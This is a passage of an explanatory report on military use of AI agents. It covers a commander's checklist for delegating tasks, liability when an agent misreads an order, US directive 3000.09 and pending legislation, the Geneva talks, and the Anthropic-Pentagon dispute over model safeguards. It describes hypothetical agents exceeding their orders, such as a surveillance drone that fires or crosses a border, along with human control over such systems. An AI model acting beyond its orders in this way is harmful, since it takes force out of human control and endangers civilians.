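Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting such agents. She instead wants governments to stop treating human approval as the main safeguard. In her view, they should test people and agents together, keep some rules in ordinary code that no language model interprets, and decide how far removed a human judgment may be from the outcome.

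This puts her at odds with Nichols, even though he would not delegate physical attack. An intelligence unit made up of AI agents would comply with his rule, but it could fail her standard if aircraft then bombed what it found.

### Five questions about a task

A commander who has to decide about one particular job can draw on all these views by asking five questions.

- Can somebody check the result before it takes effect, using evidence that did not come from the agent?
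- Can somebody undo it, and how quickly?
- What does delay cost, and who pays?
- How has this version of the agent performed on this kind of task, including when it could not succeed within its limits?
- Who can refuse, and does a refusal stop the action?

The answers affect one another. A result that nobody can undo needs a good check first, while one that is easy to undo may need only an occasional check. If delay is harmful, the commander can make some decisions in advance, which is safer than dropping the check.

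Some writers think the danger of delay will outweigh every other concern. An essay in Small Wars Journal considers a war between armed forces that have artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task. It argues that the side that slows down to let humans intervene will have its forces shattered. If that is right, people would have to set limits on the AI before such a war began. The argument gives no reason to rush staff work that isn't a race against an enemy.

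Here are plausible answers for three tasks at the river crossing.

| | Supply planning | Surveillance | Approval of a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | A supply officer can compare loads with what units need | An officer can look at the pictures, but not at what the drones missed | Needs recent evidence from a separate source |
| Undo | Usually possible until the trucks arrive | The drone can return, but a lost surprise is gone | Impossible |
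| Cost of delay | Low, until a unit is about to run out | Moderate, because the enemy may move | Almost nothing for an old depot, lives for a launcher about to fire |
| Testing | Many past deliveries to compare with | Many flights, but fewer against decoys | Few realistic cases |
| Refusal | Supply officer | Officer in charge of the drones | Reviewer, legal adviser and commander |

An AI agent can draft a brigade's whole supply plan, and an officer can check a sample of the loads. But a person should approve any decision with effects beyond supply, even if every load is correct. For example, sending thirty fuel tankers down the road to a ford would show the enemy where the brigade intends to cross.

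For surveillance, the agent could move drones freely inside an agreed area and ask before sending them outside it. A person should look at some of the footage the agent marked as unimportant. Any of its reports that may lead to an attack need the same checks as a proposed strike.

An agent can help with a strike without approving it. It could search for evidence against striking the target, such as a playground on a recent satellite image, and send what it finds to the reviewer. Approval should stay with a person who has evidence from other sources and can stop the strike by refusing. The commander has no reason to delegate approval for the old depot, since waiting another hour would do almost no harm. For a launcher about to fire, the commander can approve a narrow category of targets beforehand, but should record this as delegation.

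### When nobody intended or foresaw the misreading

In the military, commanders are responsible for everything their units do, but their criminal responsibility is narrower. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes that result from their failure to control their forces properly if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the treaty, but an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on a version of this principle in 1945.

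The doctrine of command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, such as a soldier shooting prisoners. A drone that misreads an order commits no crime because it has no guilty mind. A prosecutor would have to look at the commander's own conduct, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. If the commander meant the drone only to watch and it fired, the attack may be wrongful even though no one committed a crime.

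"Nobody foresaw it" can also hide a risk that somebody accepted. Suppose tests show that an agent misreads one order in 50, and a headquarters gives it 100 orders. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misreading is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Whoever approved the agent for this work should have expected it to misread an order at some point, even though no one could have predicted which order or how. Accepting that risk may be reasonable for fuel deliveries but would be very hard to defend for strikes.

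In the case of the drone that crossed the border, much depends on what people knew.

| What happened beforehand | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| Tests showed drones crossing borders, and the commander read the results | The commander |
| Tests showed it, but the supplier kept the results back | The supplier |
| The agent needed the border stated in its order, and the staff left it out | The staff officer who wrote the order and the commander who approved it |
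| Thorough tests showed nothing of the kind, and the order was clear | Perhaps no individual |

An army can hold careless officers responsible by removing them from command, without proving a crime. A state can also pay for harm when no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without accepting legal liability.

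Annett argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence* that faster tools do not lessen human accountability in command. The principle is sound, but it can lead to blaming the nearest officer. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. An officer with four seconds to stop an attack is in that position, and the people who decided that four seconds was enough bear more responsibility than the officer does.

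### The American rules

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires the weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every target.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The main exemptions are weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of these waivers, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is listed in AGORA,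 a database of AI laws.

The directive covers misread orders. Its definition of an "unintended engagement" includes force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, so an attack can count as one even if nothing in the weapon broke. A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. That could apply when an armed force replaces the language model inside a weapon, but the directive leaves officials to decide how much change requires a new review.

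The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets therefore appears to fall outside it, however much it influences a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring the agents that worry Davidovic under weapons policy.

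The directive's 2026 update was due by 3 September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. President Trump set the deadline on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a review every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the rewritten directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that enemies might trick hastily fielded systems into causing incidents that make the United States lose access to foreign bases. It is hard to judge how strict the existing weapons reviews are because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them.

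Congress may put some of this into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence act that a Senate committee approved in June. The draft would make the directive's reviews a legal requirement and require ways to supervise and stop a system, along with records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also set up a register of failures and near misses, which could supply the missing evidence on how often military agents misread orders. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was unclear whether the Senate text would pass. The Pentagon office that would oversee the testing also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

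### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The draft text of December 2025, which Davidovic quotes, calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to keep the weapons' use and effects within international law. This includes the rules on distinction, proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military gain) and precautions in attack.

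The draft phrase is a compromise. It adds "control" to the American standard of "judgment", but "context-appropriate" allows people to exercise both before they launch a weapon. Hepworth and colleagues see the phrase as a move away from meaningful human control. The phrase alone also doesn't settle whether control means anything if a person supervises a fleet of drones but can't intervene in time, or approves a target without understanding the software's reasoning. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, raises both cases in *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*.

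On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and states have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Commanders therefore have no new rules to follow yet, but the existing law of war still applies to any weapon they use.

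### Promises about nuclear weapons

The best-known promises to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons are those the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 and a similar joint statement by the United States and China in November 2024. These are statements of policy, and outsiders would find them hard to verify. They cover only the final decision, so AI could still be used in early warning and in choosing targets.

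The Senate committee's draft has the same gap. Liang reports that it would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. If a president had ten minutes to choose between two options that software had selected, the president would still make the decision, but by Davidovic's standard, much of the explanation for the choice would lie with the software.

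### Who may limit a model's military use

A supplier may also want the power to refuse some uses of its AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the department accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

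On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The air campaign against Iran began the next day, and Claude was powering part of Maven.

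One reason to let a company set limits is that it may know better than its customers where a model fails. Companies can also normally choose what they sell and for what purpose. And "any lawful use" is a loose limit, because American policy permits autonomous weapons and the law on them is unsettled.

Voters can remove a government that misuses force, but not a company's executives. A supplier that can alter or disable a model could also leave troops without it during a fight. The White House memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can alter or disable a model without the government's approval. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz note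 that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators.

The courts have split over designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company sought a rehearing. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

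These rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and don't settle who should decide what a model may do in war. It would help to distinguish a limit that a company states before a sale from a power to switch the model off later. A headquarters can plan around a stated limit by buying another model or giving the task to people, but not around a shutdown in mid-operation. A contract could allow the limit and rule out the shutdown. The Pentagon rejects both by demanding "any lawful use". Legislation could set the same limits for every supplier.

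Nichols would avoid dependence on suppliers by giving units models they control. He would also remove the refusals that companies build in, then have officials retest the model before a unit uses it. This would prevent an agent from refusing a lawful order, but it would also remove one possible check on an unlawful one. Whether the unit uses a supplier's model or a modified one, the commander needs to know before the mission which orders the model will refuse and which person will refuse the orders that the model should not carry out.
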